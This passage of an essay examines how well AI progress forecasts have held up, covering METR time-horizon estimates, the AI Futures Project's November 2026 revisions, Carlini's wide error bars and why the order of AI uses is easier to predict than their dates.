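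One-year forecasts have sometimes been very accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median was 20 points too low. Forecasts also seem to vary a good deal depending on who is asked. The survey's respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected by the end of 2026.

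Over a longer period, forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Carlini recalls that in the 1970s Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and finds their forecasts about right overall. So the past 18 months aren't enough reason to expect faster progress than everyone else does.

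Forecasters can also easily overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 made that guess look far too low, and a post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, raised it to over 100 hours. In November, the figure on METR's new tasks was about a working week. Although the tasks are different, that is closer to the original guess than to the revised one.

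### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little. In the November update, every author forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

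METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research changed the minds of Lifland and colleagues most. The dates they derived from it still depend on what they extrapolate. Extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, while extrapolating the share of research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

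*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical.

These revisions are less independent than they look, because forecasters made many of them in response to the same METR report. If METR is wrong about Anthropic, several forecasts are wrong for the same reason. A date that forecasters move by a year or more in three months was never precise, even if the new one turns out to be correct.

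### Carlini's wide error bars

In March 2025 Carlini argued that everyone should be very uncertain about the future of language models. Carlini would not have been surprised if, within three to five years, they did most or all economically useful mental work better than human experts, or if the models of 2030 were only better and cheaper versions of those of 2025. Carlini expected something in between, but thought it a mistake to rule out either possibility.

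The case for rapid progress was that some technologies can be used to build better versions of themselves. Engineers used computers to design better computers, and precise machine tools to make more precise ones. Carlini proposed a test of whether language models were like this. If nobody showed within a year or two how to train new models on the output of current ones, rapid progress would become much less likely. Carlini thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had already almost done this with its R1 model, by having an earlier model attempt hard problems and then training it on the attempts that worked.

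Carlini also listed limits that people might believe in, and thought the last of these to remain might be an inability to produce new knowledge. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics by October 2026. So the evidence since Carlini wrote favours the faster of the two futures, though a plateau could still begin at any time.

A forecast with error bars wide enough to allow for everything can't turn out wrong, but it doesn't help anyone plan. Probabilities are more useful. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform the best human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their estimate leaves room for Carlini's caution, because it also implies a 35 to 65% chance that this won't happen.

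### Order is easier to predict than dates

History is a better guide to the direction of change than to its speed. Costs clearly fell for 53 of Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies, though survivorship bias probably inflates that share. Language models are widely used, and their developers have plenty of money and a strong reason to improve them, so most of their present faults will probably become rarer.

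The order in which uses become practical is also fairly predictable. Suppose one job can tolerate failures in 1% of cases, and a similar job in only 0.01%. If failures keep getting rarer, the first job will become practical no later than the second, whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. The wait between them is much harder to predict. It would be about nine years at the rate for transistors and 66 years at the rate for a typical chemical. If failures levelled off at 0.1%, the second job would never become practical.

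Language models should therefore become dependable sooner for work in which mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. For example, a company can safely use an agent to write automatically tested code sooner than it can use the same agent to give legal advice that no lawyer reads.

This reasoning works only for jobs that need similar abilities. How hard a job is for people is a poor guide to how soon a language model can do it reliably. AI solved a famous mathematical problem in September 2026, and a month later popular chatbots were still getting 14% of practical questions about voting wrong.
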